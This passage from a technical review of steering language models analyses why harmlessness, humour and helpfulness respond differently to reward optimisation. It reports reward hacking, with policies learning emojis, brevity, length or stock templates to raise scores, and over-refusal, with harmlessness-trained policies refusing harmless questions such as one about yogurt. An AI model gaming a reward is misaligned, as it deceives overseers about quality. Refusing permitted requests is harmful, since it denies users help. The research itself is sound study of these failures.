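| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | −0.95 → 0.93 | 54% | **92%** | 78% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 1.38 → 1.08 | 82% | **100%** | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 1.59 → 1.97 | 82% | **96%** | 76% |

GPT-4 judged that harmlessness improved most reliably on all four models. Helpfulness ranked last for improvement on Gemma and Mistral, while humour ranked last on the two Llama models. The humour score rose by 1.88 on Mistral, which had the lowest humour score before steering. It fell by 0.30 on Llama-2-7B-chat, which already scored 1.38 before steering.

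### Thirty-six writing traits

Three qualities are too few to show what the ones that move have in common. Subbiah and colleagues built steering vectors for 36 writing traits on two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took the traits from PLUME, a benchmark for personalised writing in which each imaginary user has a set of preferences, such as rhyme, slang and screenplay style.

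To build the vector for a trait, they went through these steps:

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote instructions that asked for the trait, instructions that asked the model to avoid it, and everyday questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee.
2. The model to be steered answered the questions under both kinds of instruction, giving about 5,000 replies per trait. A stronger model couldn't do this part, because the method needs the steered model's own activations.
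3. The researchers kept replies that GPT-4.1-mini scored above 50 out of 100 for the trait as positive examples, and replies below 50 as negative ones.
4. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each group and subtracted one average from the other.

In symbols, with h for the activations at a given layer,

v = mean of h (replies with the trait) − mean of h (replies without it)

During generation they replaced the activation h at every token with h + αv, where α sets the strength. They chose the layer and α for each trait with the search described earlier.

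Even with this tuning, some vectors barely produced the trait and others produced incoherent text. Llama more often failed to show the trait, while Qwen more often became incoherent. The two models agreed on a number of traits at both ends of the ranking:

| Result | Traits |
|---|---|
| In the top ten on both models | Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis |
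| In the bottom ten on both models | Rhyme, screenplay, tweet style, question-and-answer structure, third-person perspective, conditional expressions |
| Very effective on one model but not the other | Emojis (Qwen), onomatopoeia (Llama) |

Bullet points, step-by-step structure and formal tone may rank high partly because chat assistants often produce them without steering. That can't explain every success, because formal and informal tone are both in the top ten. An unsteered model can hardly score high on both, so steering must have shifted at least one of them.

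Subbiah and colleagues think that traits respond best to steering when they match the usual output of language models and affect the structure or style of the whole text. They think steering fails on less conventional devices that affect some parts of the text more than others, such as rhyme, which matters mostly at the ends of lines.

I doubt

 that the "whole text" part of this explanation holds up. Capitals for emphasis and rhetorical questions touch only a few words or sentences, and both steer well. Screenplay, tweet style, question-and-answer structure and third-person perspective shape the entire reply, and all four fail. By this count only six of the twelve traits fit. The appeal to convention does better, since assistants seldom write screenplays, but they seldom use capitals for emphasis either.

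The formula suggests another explanation, which is that steering works better for traits that can grow a little stronger anywhere in a text, such as informality, because a steering vector gives the same push at every token. Rhyme needs a particular word at a particular place, depending on how an earlier line ended, and a screenplay has to switch between speakers and stage directions. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why third-person perspective fails.

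### Moving the vectors to new tasks

All these results come from short questions like those used to produce the vectors. Subbiah and colleagues then applied the same vectors to 125 summarising tasks and 100 email-writing tasks. The sources included news articles, forum posts, film reviews and scientific papers.

Many traits became much weaker, more of them in summaries than in emails. The authors suggest that a strong style comes less naturally in summaries because summarising is an impersonal task. Second-person narrative and the use of headers transferred poorly on both models. Tweet style, however, became much stronger in the new task on both models, though it was in the bottom ten on the short questions. PLUME asks for tweet style in summaries of forum posts, which may have helped because summaries are already short.

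The judge changed from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-4o when the task changed, so some of the apparent loss may come from GPT-4o being stricter or scoring differently in other ways. The change of judge is unlikely to explain why some traits fell while tweet style rose, unless the two judges also disagree about particular traits.

### Vividness

Five of the 36 traits relate to vividness: imagery, similes, personification, hyperbole and onomatopoeia. Imagery is the closest match, because its definition specifies "vivid imagery to describe aspects of the response".

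The only clear published result is for onomatopoeia, whose vector works very well on Llama but not on Qwen. The Llama result fits poorly with the idea that whole-text traits steer best, since onomatopoeia affects single words.

None of imagery, similes, personification and hyperbole was among the ten easiest traits on both models or among the ten hardest on both. Any of them could still have done well on one model and badly on the other, as onomatopoeia did. This evidence is weak, but it does not support treating vividness as either easy or hopeless.

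The new tasks are a reason for some pessimism because four of the five traits fall under summarization, where steering weakened more often. PLUME assigns imagery and onomatopoeia to summaries of film reviews, similes to summaries of news, personification to summaries of scientific abstracts, and hyperbole to emails.

A reply can also use these devices without being vivid. A judge who scores how strongly a reply expresses the trait has reason to give a high mark to one with a stale simile in every sentence. A plain description with one well-chosen detail may be more vivid and score lower. The results also don't show how vividness would respond to a reward model, because the vectors come from a difference between two averages, and only the layer and strength were tuned against a score.

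Chen and colleagues tested a related quality, creativity, which their reward model had not seen as a preference in training. Each request asked for a response that was creative or factual, expert or elementary, and informative or concise, which gave eight combinations. PAD improved the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, on all eight. But every request for creativity included two other preferences, so we can't tell from this result how easily creativity moves on its own.

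### How far the order carries over

The order of traits from easiest to hardest seems to be partly the same on Qwen and Llama, at least with the same method, questions and judge. As a rough check, if the two rankings were unrelated, their top tens would share about three traits. They share six, which would happen by chance only about one time in 70, and the bottom tens also share six. Part of the agreement could come from the judge, if GPT-4.1-mini finds bullet points easier to recognise than conditional expressions.

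Harmlessness, helpfulness and humour show a similar pattern. With PAD as the steering method and GPT-4 as the scorer, harmlessness moved most on all four additional base models, but humour's rank varied by model. Changing only the steering method, from PAD to MetaAligner, reduced a large gain in humour to a small one and made helpfulness the quality that moved most. The evidence supports the claim that some qualities respond much more readily than others, but it doesn't support a general ranking such as "humour is easier than helpfulness" unless the starting model, steering method and scorer are specified.

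## First explanation: what the starting model already writes

Every steering method starts from an existing language model, and the simplest explanation for why some qualities are easier to strengthen than others is that they are already more common in that model's output. Suppose a model refuses dubious requests one time in five and writes a good joke one time in a thousand. On this explanation, making it refuse more often is easier than making it funny, because it already refuses regularly.

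### Why the best policy only reweights

The case for this explanation begins with the formula for the best policy, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by exp(reward/β). Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves the formula without calculus. For a single prompt, take the candidate policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all replies. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective gives, for any policy π,

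E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every π. The KL in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the unique best policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result in the more usual way, by setting derivatives to zero.

Perfect optimisation therefore changes only the odds between replies. If one reply scores 0.3 higher than another and β is 0.1, steering multiplies the odds in its favour by e³, or about 20. If its odds against the other reply started at one in a million, they rise to only about one in 50,000.

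### Spread and gain

Write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means stronger steering, and J for the policy's average reward. Dymetman shows that the slope of log Z with respect to λ is J. Differentiating once more gives

dJ/dλ = E[r²] − (E[r])² = Var(r)

The average reward thus rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward among the policy's own replies. If all the replies score the same, changing β has no effect on the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a more general version. Under the best policy, the average of any property of the text changes by that property's covariance with exp(r/β) in the starting model, divided by Z. When the property is the reward itself and steering is weak, this reduces to the variance result above.

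The KL divergence equals λJ − log Z, and its slope is λ · Var(r). For weak steering, the gain is therefore about λV and the KL about λ²V/2, where V is the variance under the starting model. Eliminating λ gives

gain ≈ √(2 · KL · V)

In the joke-teller example, the starting model's humour scores have a variance of 0.063. With all the weight on humour and β at 0.2, the divergence is 0.61 nats, so the approximation predicts a gain of 0.28, close to the actual gain of 0.27. With β at 0.05, the divergence is 4.0 nats and the approximation predicts a gain of 0.71. The actual gain is only 0.57, partly because no reply scores above 0.9.

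*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a limit of the same form. If the rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, no policy can gain more than s · √(2 · KL). A KL of two nats therefore allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and a gain of four standard deviations requires at least eight nats. The limit matches experiments from 2023 in which Gao and colleagues found that the true reward first rose with the square root of the KL and later levelled off or fell.

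This result is a problem for the explanation because, at equal KL, every quality can gain the same number of its own standard deviations. A small spread would then limit the gain only in reward points, whose scale is arbitrary. Spread still matters if researchers fix β instead of the KL, as they usually do. The gain is then about V/β, so a quality with half the standard deviation gains only half as many of its own standard deviations. Real scores also may not follow a normal distribution. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) finds that the tails of the reward under the starting model limit the gain, so the gain depends on how often that model writes something that scores exceptionally well.

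### A common refusal and a rare joke

The tails matter most for a quality that a reply either has or lacks. If such a quality is scored 1 or 0 and appears in a share p of the starting model's replies, steering adds 1/β to its log-odds. Making the quality certain requires a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the starting model, because every reply that has it becomes 1/p times as likely. The table compares a polite refusal with a base rate of 20% and a good joke with a base rate of 0.1%. The numbers are invented.

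| | Polite refusal | Good joke |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the starting model's replies | 20% | 0.1% |
| Variance of the score | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| Share after steering with 1/β = 3 | 83% | 2% |
| KL needed for a share of 50% | 0.22 nats | 2.8 nats |
| KL needed for certainty | 1.6 nats | 6.9 nats |
| Highest share possible with 1.6 nats | 100% | 32% |
| Chance of at least one in 16 samples | 97% | 1.6% |
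| Chance of at least one in 64 samples | over 99.99% | 6.2% |

The joke is 200 times rarer than the refusal, but making it certain takes only 4.3 times as many nats as making the refusal certain. An ideal optimiser using 1.6 nats would make a third of the replies funny, so a low base rate is a fairly mild handicap for such an optimiser.

The joke's rarity severely limits any method that has to find it by sampling. Best-of-16 picks a refusal 97% of the time but a joke only 1.6% of the time, and picking a joke 97% of the time would take about 3,600 samples. The usual formula for the KL of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 regardless of which quality is being selected for. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true KL can be far lower, and gives an example where it never exceeds 0.69 nats however large n becomes. In the invented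 case, the true KL is 1.4 nats for the refusal and 0.03 for the joke. Best-of-16 hardly changes the model's humour because the 16 samples usually don't include a joke.

This may explain why the humour score rose by only 0.14 when Chen and colleagues had a reward model pick the best of ten finished replies.

The table also shows a weakness in using variance to predict difficulty. The variance of a yes/no score is p(1 − p), which is the same at 99.9% as at 0.1%. A model that is almost always funny therefore has the same low variance as one that almost never is, even though the first has little room to improve. Researchers also need the average score to distinguish them, and preferably a few thousand samples per prompt to see whether anything better ever appears.

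### Drawing four times as many samples

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, drew 16, 32 and 64 replies per prompt from one model. A language model graded helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the safety classifier LlamaGuard marked each reply safe or unsafe. On ordinary requests for help, the share of replies scoring 4 or 5 changed by less than 2% between 16 and 64 samples. On prompts designed to test safety, more than 30% of replies got the lowest helpfulness score at every sample size.

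Both results look flat, but probably for different reasons. The model was already near the top of the scale on the ordinary requests. On the safety prompts, its replies were often safe but useless, and replies that were both safe and helpful seem to have been rare. The table above shows the same pattern. Going from 16 to 64 samples adds almost nothing for the refusal, which is already nearly certain to appear, and less than five percentage points for the joke.

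However, if the shares count every reply, they should stay the same with more samples whether or not there is a ceiling, because all the replies come from the same distribution. Only the *best* reply to each prompt can improve. The relevant claim from Huang and colleagues is therefore that the highest achievable helpfulness on safety prompts did not rise either.

They also trained Llama-3 on pairs of replies chosen from these pools, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The win rates below are against Llama-3 before this training.

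| Training | Harmless replies | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 50% |
| Safety only | 90% | 36% |
| Helpfulness only | 30% | **68%** |
| Both at once, 16 samples | **99.5%** | 54% |
| Both at once, 64 samples | 99.4% | 54% |
| One after the other, 16 samples | 99.8% | 40% |
| One after the other, 32 samples | 97.9% | 34% |
| One after the other, 64 samples | 97.5% | 46% |

When Huang and colleagues trained on both qualities at once, quadrupling the samples made no difference. When they trained on one quality after the other, the win rate fell at 32 samples and rose by 12 points at 64, so more samples may help when the qualities are trained in sequence.

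They conclude that the prompt itself limits the rewards. But training on helpfulness alone reached a win rate of 68%, so the starting model's replies can't explain why joint training reached only 54%. Most of the gap comes from also requiring safety, which suggests that the qualities conflict rather than that the starting model rarely writes good replies.

Their remedy supports the explanation better. They took prompts that allowed only one quality and rewrote them so that a good reply had to be both safe and helpful, then kept the versions on which the model's own replies varied most usefully. Training on these prompts improved the combined score by an average of 4.6%. Changing what the model was likely to write changed how far the scores moved, although the new prompts also differed in other ways.

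### Why a flat reward teaches slowly

Reinforcement learning depends on the spread of scores even more directly than best-of-n does. It favours samples that score above average, so if all the samples score nearly the same, the updates nearly cancel.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this formally in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V to the power −1/3, where V is the average variance in reward among replies to the same prompt when training begins. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The delay applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score. They also show that the slope can't suddenly steepen early in training, because its rate of change shrinks as the slope does.

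Accuracy doesn't help, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that gives three jokes 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 can rank them perfectly and still provide almost no signal. Razin and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting where every possible reply has its own adjustable parameter, that training a policy can take arbitrarily long with a perfectly accurate reward model but be quick with one that gets almost every comparison wrong. The inaccurate model only has to give a very high score to one good reply. Training time is then at most proportional to 1/p, where p is that reply's starting probability. If the refusal and the joke were single replies, this upper limit would be 200 times higher for the joke.

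To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B with seven rewards, using ArmoRM to stand in for human judgement:

1. Five reward models learned from ArmoRM's preferences, with between 0% and 100% of their training pairs written by the policy itself.
2. ArmoRM served directly as a sixth reward.
3. The seventh was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together, which left the ranking intact.

Razin and colleagues put all seven rewards on the same scale before training. The squeezed reward had a variance of 0.11 among the policy's replies, while the five learned models ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The learned models ranked pairs of the policy's own replies correctly only 59% to 66% of the time, yet training on them raised the ArmoRM score much faster than training on the squeezed reward. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned model could even raise the ArmoRM score more than training on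 ArmoRM did. Across the five learned models and the squeezed one, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with improvement in the training reward after one epoch, and 0.83 with improvement in the ArmoRM score.

The estimate is loose because it rests on only six points, one of which was flat by design. The advantage also faded with enough training, as the ArmoRM score levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes began to fall. In a second experiment with public reward models, one had the highest variance on every starting model. Its own score rose the most, but it was inaccurate and didn't produce the best text. Which reward model worked best depended on the starting model.

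Razin and colleagues compared rewards for one overall preference, but extending their result to separate qualities seems reasonable. If a policy's replies differ a lot in harmlessness and hardly at all in vividness, the policy should learn more slowly from the vividness reward. But low variance in the vividness reward could also come from a reward model that can't distinguish vivid replies from dull ones, or from annotators who disagreed about which replies were vivid.

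Standardising rewards within each group of samples, as GRPO does, should weaken the effect unless every sample in the group gets the same reward. If the starting model writes a joke in 0.1% of samples, 98% of groups of 16 contain no joke and so provide no training signal about jokes.

### How training narrows the choice

Most steering experiments start from a language model that developers have already trained to follow instructions, and often on human preferences too. This earlier training reduces the variety of the model's replies, which researchers call mode collapse.

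Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame part of it on the people who choose between replies. They took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer in which both replies had the same rating for correctness, and found that raters tended to find the reply with more predictable wording more helpful. They call this typicality bias and model it as

r(x, y) = true reward + α · log π₀(y | x)

plus a term that is the same for all replies to a prompt. Their estimates of α are 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model measures the predictability. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

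π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ · exp(true reward / β),  with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose three jokes are equally funny and the starting model writes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With γ = 2, the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. With γ = 4, the first joke's share rises to 94% and the rarest joke nearly disappears, even though it is as funny as the others.

The estimates of α come from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. Plugging in 0.57 would therefore not give a realistic γ. Some predictable replies may also be easier to follow, in which case raters were right to prefer them.

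Typicality bias is only one possible cause. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the standard objective itself favours concentrated policies when the penalty is weak. For example, with β at 0.05, a reply that scores 0.1 higher than a rival equally likely under the starting model becomes 7.4 times as common as that rival.

The loss of variety is large, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model continue poems and measured how much its continuations differed in meaning, with 100% as the maximum. The raw model scored 45.4%. It scored 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, and 10.8% after preference training with DPO.

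Which training stage reduces diversity most depends on the model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through training. The version that learned to reason from two teacher models lost 62% of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning and 4% in preference training. The other version, which had more varied examples, lost 38% and 23%. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced the recurrence of lighthouses and the name Elias in one open model's fiction to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

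*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that narrowing isn't inevitable. On survey questions, three of the four models tested gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On programming tasks, some models were more varied than human programmers. With enough human examples, fine-tuning brought all four models close to the human level on the surveys and moved them towards it on the programming tasks. This is encouraging for anyone with a large collection of varied jokes, although the study covers imitation, not preference training.

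### Humour and vividness after the narrowing

The jokes varied little. When Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate how different two replies were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes averaged 1.83, poems 1.90 and stories 2.74.

Less variety doesn't have to mean less spread in the humour score, though. A hundred different jokes could all be equally weak, while two replies could differ widely in how funny they are. Karouzos and colleagues found that training reduced the variety of Olmo's stories from the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories per prompt to about 2.6, yet a language-model judge preferred the trained model's stories more than 97% of the time. A version that skipped supervised fine-tuning and preference training kept almost all its variety, but its stories beat the raw model's only about half the time.

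Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with an effect on steering. Their method raised the humour score by around two points on the two models that had only been fine-tuned, but by well under one point or not at all on the three instruction-tuned or chat models. Two of those three already scored high on the humour classifier, so a ceiling could explain their results. The third, Gemma-2B, had plenty of room to improve, so it is better evidence for narrowing, but it is also the smallest of the five models.

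The evidence on vividness is only indirect. Zhang and colleagues print three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves a cold side of the bed, and two of them dwell on her favourite mug or a lipstick stain on her coffee mug. These details are concrete, and a judge might well give them decent marks for imagery. If most of a model's stories are about this vivid, a vividness reward has little to select among, so the average score would start out respectable and hardly move. A less familiar image would help a reader more, but typicality bias works against unfamiliar wording in particular. This is speculation from three stories, and measuring the spread of vividness scores before and after preference training would test it directly.

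The starting model can often still write the replies missing from its usual output. Zhang and colleagues asked for five jokes together with their probabilities, which raised the rated difference between jokes from 1.83 to 3.01. Asking for five jokes without probabilities raised it to 2.93, so the probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities worked no better than asking for a full list of answers. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusts a model's weights instead. On a test that asks for words as unrelated as possible, the ten most common words from each of six unmodified models made up an average of 25.5% of that model's answers, and the adjustment cut this share by 10.2 percentage points. The starting model's base rates for humour and vividness depend on the prompt, and probably on its size too.

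### Reaching text that sampling misses

Training can make jokes more likely before the model has written a complete one. Suppose a joke depends on ten word choices, each with a probability of 50%, so the whole joke has a probability of about 0.1%. Raising each probability to 90% raises the joke's to 35%, and a reward model that can score unfinished text can increase these probabilities one word at a time. The model also uses the same parameters for every choice, so training on mild jokes may make better ones more likely. This account fits the large lead in humour that token-by-token steering had over best-of-10.

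Under the reweighting formula, any reply with a probability above zero can become common if β is low enough. A low base rate therefore makes a quality hard to reach and slow to learn, but not impossible. Training can also stop exploring. *PRISM* (2026) points out that once a model's samples become variants of one answer, there is nothing new to reward and improvement stalls.

In mathematics, where answers are easy to check, training seems mostly to make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the raw Olmo model solved 56% of the problems on a single attempt and the reasoning version solved 93%. With 16 attempts, every version, including the raw model, solved between 94% and 97%. Whether the same is true of jokes is an open question.

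PAD mostly raised humour and MetaAligner mostly raised helpfulness, although both started from the same model. This result is harder to explain by what the starting model already writes, because the base rates were identical and can't account for the difference on their own. MetaAligner does rewrite replies with a second model, which has its own tendencies, but the case still shows that the starting model's output doesn't determine which quality will change.

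The most direct test would change only the base rate. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on enough good jokes to raise their share from 0.1% to 20%, leave the reward model unchanged, and then optimise both copies for humour with the same method and the same β. If humour rose just as slowly from 20% as from 0.1%, the explanation would be wrong. It would also be wrong if, across many qualities, the share of high-scoring replies in a few thousand samples from the starting model didn't predict the gains at equal KL. A held-out scorer would need to rate these samples, because a reward model that can't recognise good jokes would give low scores to any that appeared.

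## Second explanation: what the reward model has learned to reward

The second explanation is that a quality looks easy when its reward model rewards something simpler than the quality itself. For example, if a humour reward model gives points for emojis, a policy can raise its humour score without writing a joke. The differences between harmlessness, humour and helpfulness would then partly reflect differences between their three small reward models.

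### Harmlessness: refusals nearly always score higher

The clearest evidence is about refusals. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained small reward models on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, the helpfulness half, or both. They then tested the reward models on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting models that refuse too much. It includes dangerous requests that a model should refuse and requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, that it should answer.

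Each test pair contains a refusal and an answer. The models trained only on harmlessness scored the correct reply higher in 98.7% of pairs where refusing was correct, but in only 5.8% of pairs where answering was correct. The table presents these results as the share of pairs in which the refusal scored higher.

| Training data | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
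| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 94.2% | 4 points |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 8.6% | 3 points |
| Both | 86.1% | 36.1% | **50 points** |

The harmlessness-only models favour refusing almost regardless of whether the request is dangerous, while the helpfulness-only models favour answering to the same degree. Only the models trained on both halves distinguish the two kinds of request reasonably well. The result was similar in another pair of tests in the same study, where the harmlessness-only models were right 97.4% of the time when refusing was correct and 11.6% of the time when answering was correct.

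How accurate a scorer like this looks can depend heavily on the share of prompts that are dangerous. The harmlessness-only models are right 89% of the time when nine requests in ten are dangerous, but 15% of the time when one in ten is.

The likely cause is the training data. The harmlessness half of HH-RLHF consists largely of attempts to get the model to say something harmful, so it contains few examples in which refusing was a mistake.

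Tanwar and Atanasova's figures are averages over their own models and don't include the standard harmlessness scorer, though that scorer was also trained from GPT-2 on the same half of the dataset. Lee and colleagues observed the behaviour in the standard scorer. When harmlessness carried most of the weight, policies trained on HH-RLHF refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?", and the scorer rewarded the refusals. A reward model not used in the training penalised them.

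### Humour: brief and casual replies

The evidence on humour is more anecdotal. Lee and colleagues observed that the humour classifier favours brief, casual replies, and the prompt they use to explain each quality to the policy reflects this. It describes a humorous reply as brief and casual, with quick clarifying questions or light, playful asides, without requiring jokes.

Lee and colleagues' description fits the humour-trained model of Agnihotri and colleagues, which responded to a question about two-factor authentication by asking a clarifying question. That model presumably never saw the description, so it probably learned to do this from the classifier.

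In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the prompt and the classifier both favour brevity, which makes their effects hard to separate. Removing the descriptions and leaving only the percentages made the trade-off curves worse, especially for humour and helpfulness. The phrase "brief and casual" may give a policy more information about how to score well than the word "humour" does. But the same change also removed the description of helpfulness, so this isn't certain.

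They also took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and prompted it for humour and helpfulness instead. It covered most of a trade-off curve, although nobody had rewarded it for humour. Across their transfer tests, the trained policies covered four to five times the range achieved by prompting the starting model.

Lee and colleagues conclude that their policy learned to follow stated preferences in general. A less impressive possibility is that it learned to switch between short refusals and long answers, which also raises humour scores because the classifier scores short replies higher. Both could be true, and checking whether the gain in humour remains among replies of equal length would help to decide.

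*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of replies that score high for humour. It compares the paper's own steering method with a simpler one on a conversation about music classes for babies, in which the user has just said that repeating songs is good to some extent. With all the weight on helpfulness, both methods produced serious advice about exposing babies to music. With all the weight on humour, the simpler method's reply had emojis and a joke about not being a music expert, while the paper's method produced casual banter that included "90s, 80s, whatever. 20s? You got lucky there!" Both humour-weighted replies scored about 1.0 for humour.

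Chen, Zhu and colleagues count this as a success because the style changed with the preference, but the line about the decades is hard to recognise as a joke. If 1.0 is the classifier's probability that a text is humorous, neither reply could have scored noticeably higher by being funnier, so the reward can't push a policy from banter towards better jokes.

This is a single prompt, which the researchers chose because it left room for changes in style. It shows that the classifier can give banter top scores, but not how often it does. Scoring a good joke, a bad joke and plain small talk about the same subject would be more informative.

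### Helpfulness: longer and more detailed replies

For helpfulness, the suspected shortcut is length. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) say that general reward models' scores often follow a reply's length rather than the quality of its content. They trained policies with one such model, GRM-llama-3B, which had learned from about 80,000 preference examples. Although the training prompt asked for clear and concise replies, human evaluators found that these policies tended to write long, wordy ones.

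GRM-llama-3B scores overall preference, so this isn't direct evidence about the standard helpfulness scorer. Tanwar and Atanasova's helpfulness-only models are closer to that scorer and have a related weakness. On two ordinary chat tests, they gave the better reply the higher score 87% and 96% of the time. On four adversarial tests, which include replies that look helpful but are misleading or poor, they did so only 21% to 41% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

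The harmlessness-only models got 64% to 74% on the adversarial tests but only 16% and 18% on the ordinary chat tests. One explanation is that they give lower scores to whatever looks most helpful, which is correct when the helpful appearance is misleading. This is simpler than Tanwar and Atanasova's suggestion that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against deceptive replies, which seems too generous given the ordinary chat results.

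Lee and colleagues describe the helpfulness reward as favouring thorough, detailed answers. Adding detail is a less convenient shortcut than refusing, because a policy can use the same refusal for any prompt but has to write more about yogurt to lengthen an answer about yogurt. The extra detail is also often useful.

### How a policy finds a shortcut

A policy doesn't have to look for weaknesses in the reward model. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds them through trial and error:

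1. The policy writes replies to a batch of prompts. By chance, some are shorter or more casual than others, or contain an emoji.
2. The humour scorer gives these replies higher scores.
3. The update makes every token in a high-scoring reply more likely, including the ones that had nothing to do with the score.
4. Words about music classes appear in few other replies, so their effects mostly don't add up. An emoji or "Haha!" can appear in high-scoring replies to many different prompts, so its effects do.
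5. The next batch contains more emojis and casual phrases, and the cycle continues until nearly every reply has them. The scores then vary little, and learning slows down.

The fourth step explains why a template, which works for every prompt, is cheaper to learn than content that has to fit each prompt. Suppose a feature adds g to the reward and appears in a share p of replies. For a template, a single number b represents its log-odds on all N prompts. For a joke that has to fit its subject, each prompt x needs its own log-odds cₓ. If every prompt is equally common, the slopes of the average reward J are

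template: dJ/db = g · p(1 − p)

prompt-specific joke: dJ/dcₓ = g · p(1 − p) / N

With plain gradient ascent and the same p and g, the template's log-odds start rising N times as fast.

Lee and colleagues' BeaverTails training set has 30,000 prompts, and their policy sees each one once. If a template starts out in 1% of responses, it appears about 300 times even without becoming more common during training, and every appearance strengthens the same habit. Good jokes that start at the same rate also appear about 300 times, but each is about a different request, which the policy doesn't see again.

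A real language model falls between these two cases. It uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning one joke about a boss can make another joke about a boss more likely. Common training algorithms also partly even out gradient sizes. The template's advantage should therefore be much smaller than 30,000 to one, but it will likely remain large for a stock phrase.

This obstacle is separate from rarity. If the template and the joke each start with a probability of 1%, making either one certain requires 4.6 nats of KL per prompt. Both would be equally easy for an ideal optimiser to reach, but a policy that learns from samples would learn to produce the template first.

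The same refusal sentence or casual tone fits every prompt, while a helpful answer needs new content each time. This explanation therefore predicts that harmlessness and humour will be easier to raise than helpfulness. The GPT-4 win rates on the two main prompt sets in the PAD experiments fit this prediction. The PPO experiments of Agnihotri and colleagues fit it less well, because helpfulness moved most and harmlessness least, but their short training runs may have ended before the policies found the best shortcut.

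### When the shortcut is the right answer

However, these features are sometimes what the quality requires. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb is the harmless response, and a one-line joke is often funnier than a paragraph. Lee and colleagues make this point about BeaverTails, where they consider the prompts genuinely harmful and a refusal correct. On that dataset, a policy that learns to refuse is close to what its designers wanted.

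The objection is fair but doesn't cover every case, even on BeaverTails. Lee and colleagues' policy refused to answer the BeaverTails question about hunting for fun, but hunting is legal in many places, and advice about licences and local laws would arguably be more useful than a refusal and just as safe.

A shortcut can also stop being a good guide after a policy is trained. Suppose that 60% of jokes are brief and casual, compared with 10% of other replies, and that jokes and other replies are equally common. A brief, casual reply is then a joke 86% of the time, so a classifier that learns from this text is right to give it a high score. Now suppose a policy learns to make every reply brief and casual without becoming any funnier. Only half of its replies are jokes, as before, but the classifier now gives all of them high scores because the policy has changed the text being scored.

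Whether a shortcut is an error therefore depends on the prompts and on how far training has pushed the policy. A reward model that favors refusals would be acceptable if users made only dangerous requests, but a chat assistant gets far more harmless requests than dangerous ones, so the model would often reward refusing requests that should be answered.

### Scorers that are harder to satisfy

One way to keep a scorer from rewarding templates is to give it something specific to the prompt, such as a reference answer. A reply that would suit any question should differ from a good answer to that particular one. Li, Chang and colleagues built PrefBERT, a small scorer that compares a reply with a reference answer to the same question. They trained it on about 19,000 examples, each with a reference, a generated reply and a quality rating s from 1 to 5, to predict the rating rescaled to run from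 0 to 1, (s − 1)/4.

They then trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with GRPO, using a different reward in each run but the same training questions. GPT-4 graded the results from 1 to 5.

| Reward used in training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L, word overlap with the reference | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore, similarity of meaning to the reference | 2.47 | 3.49 |
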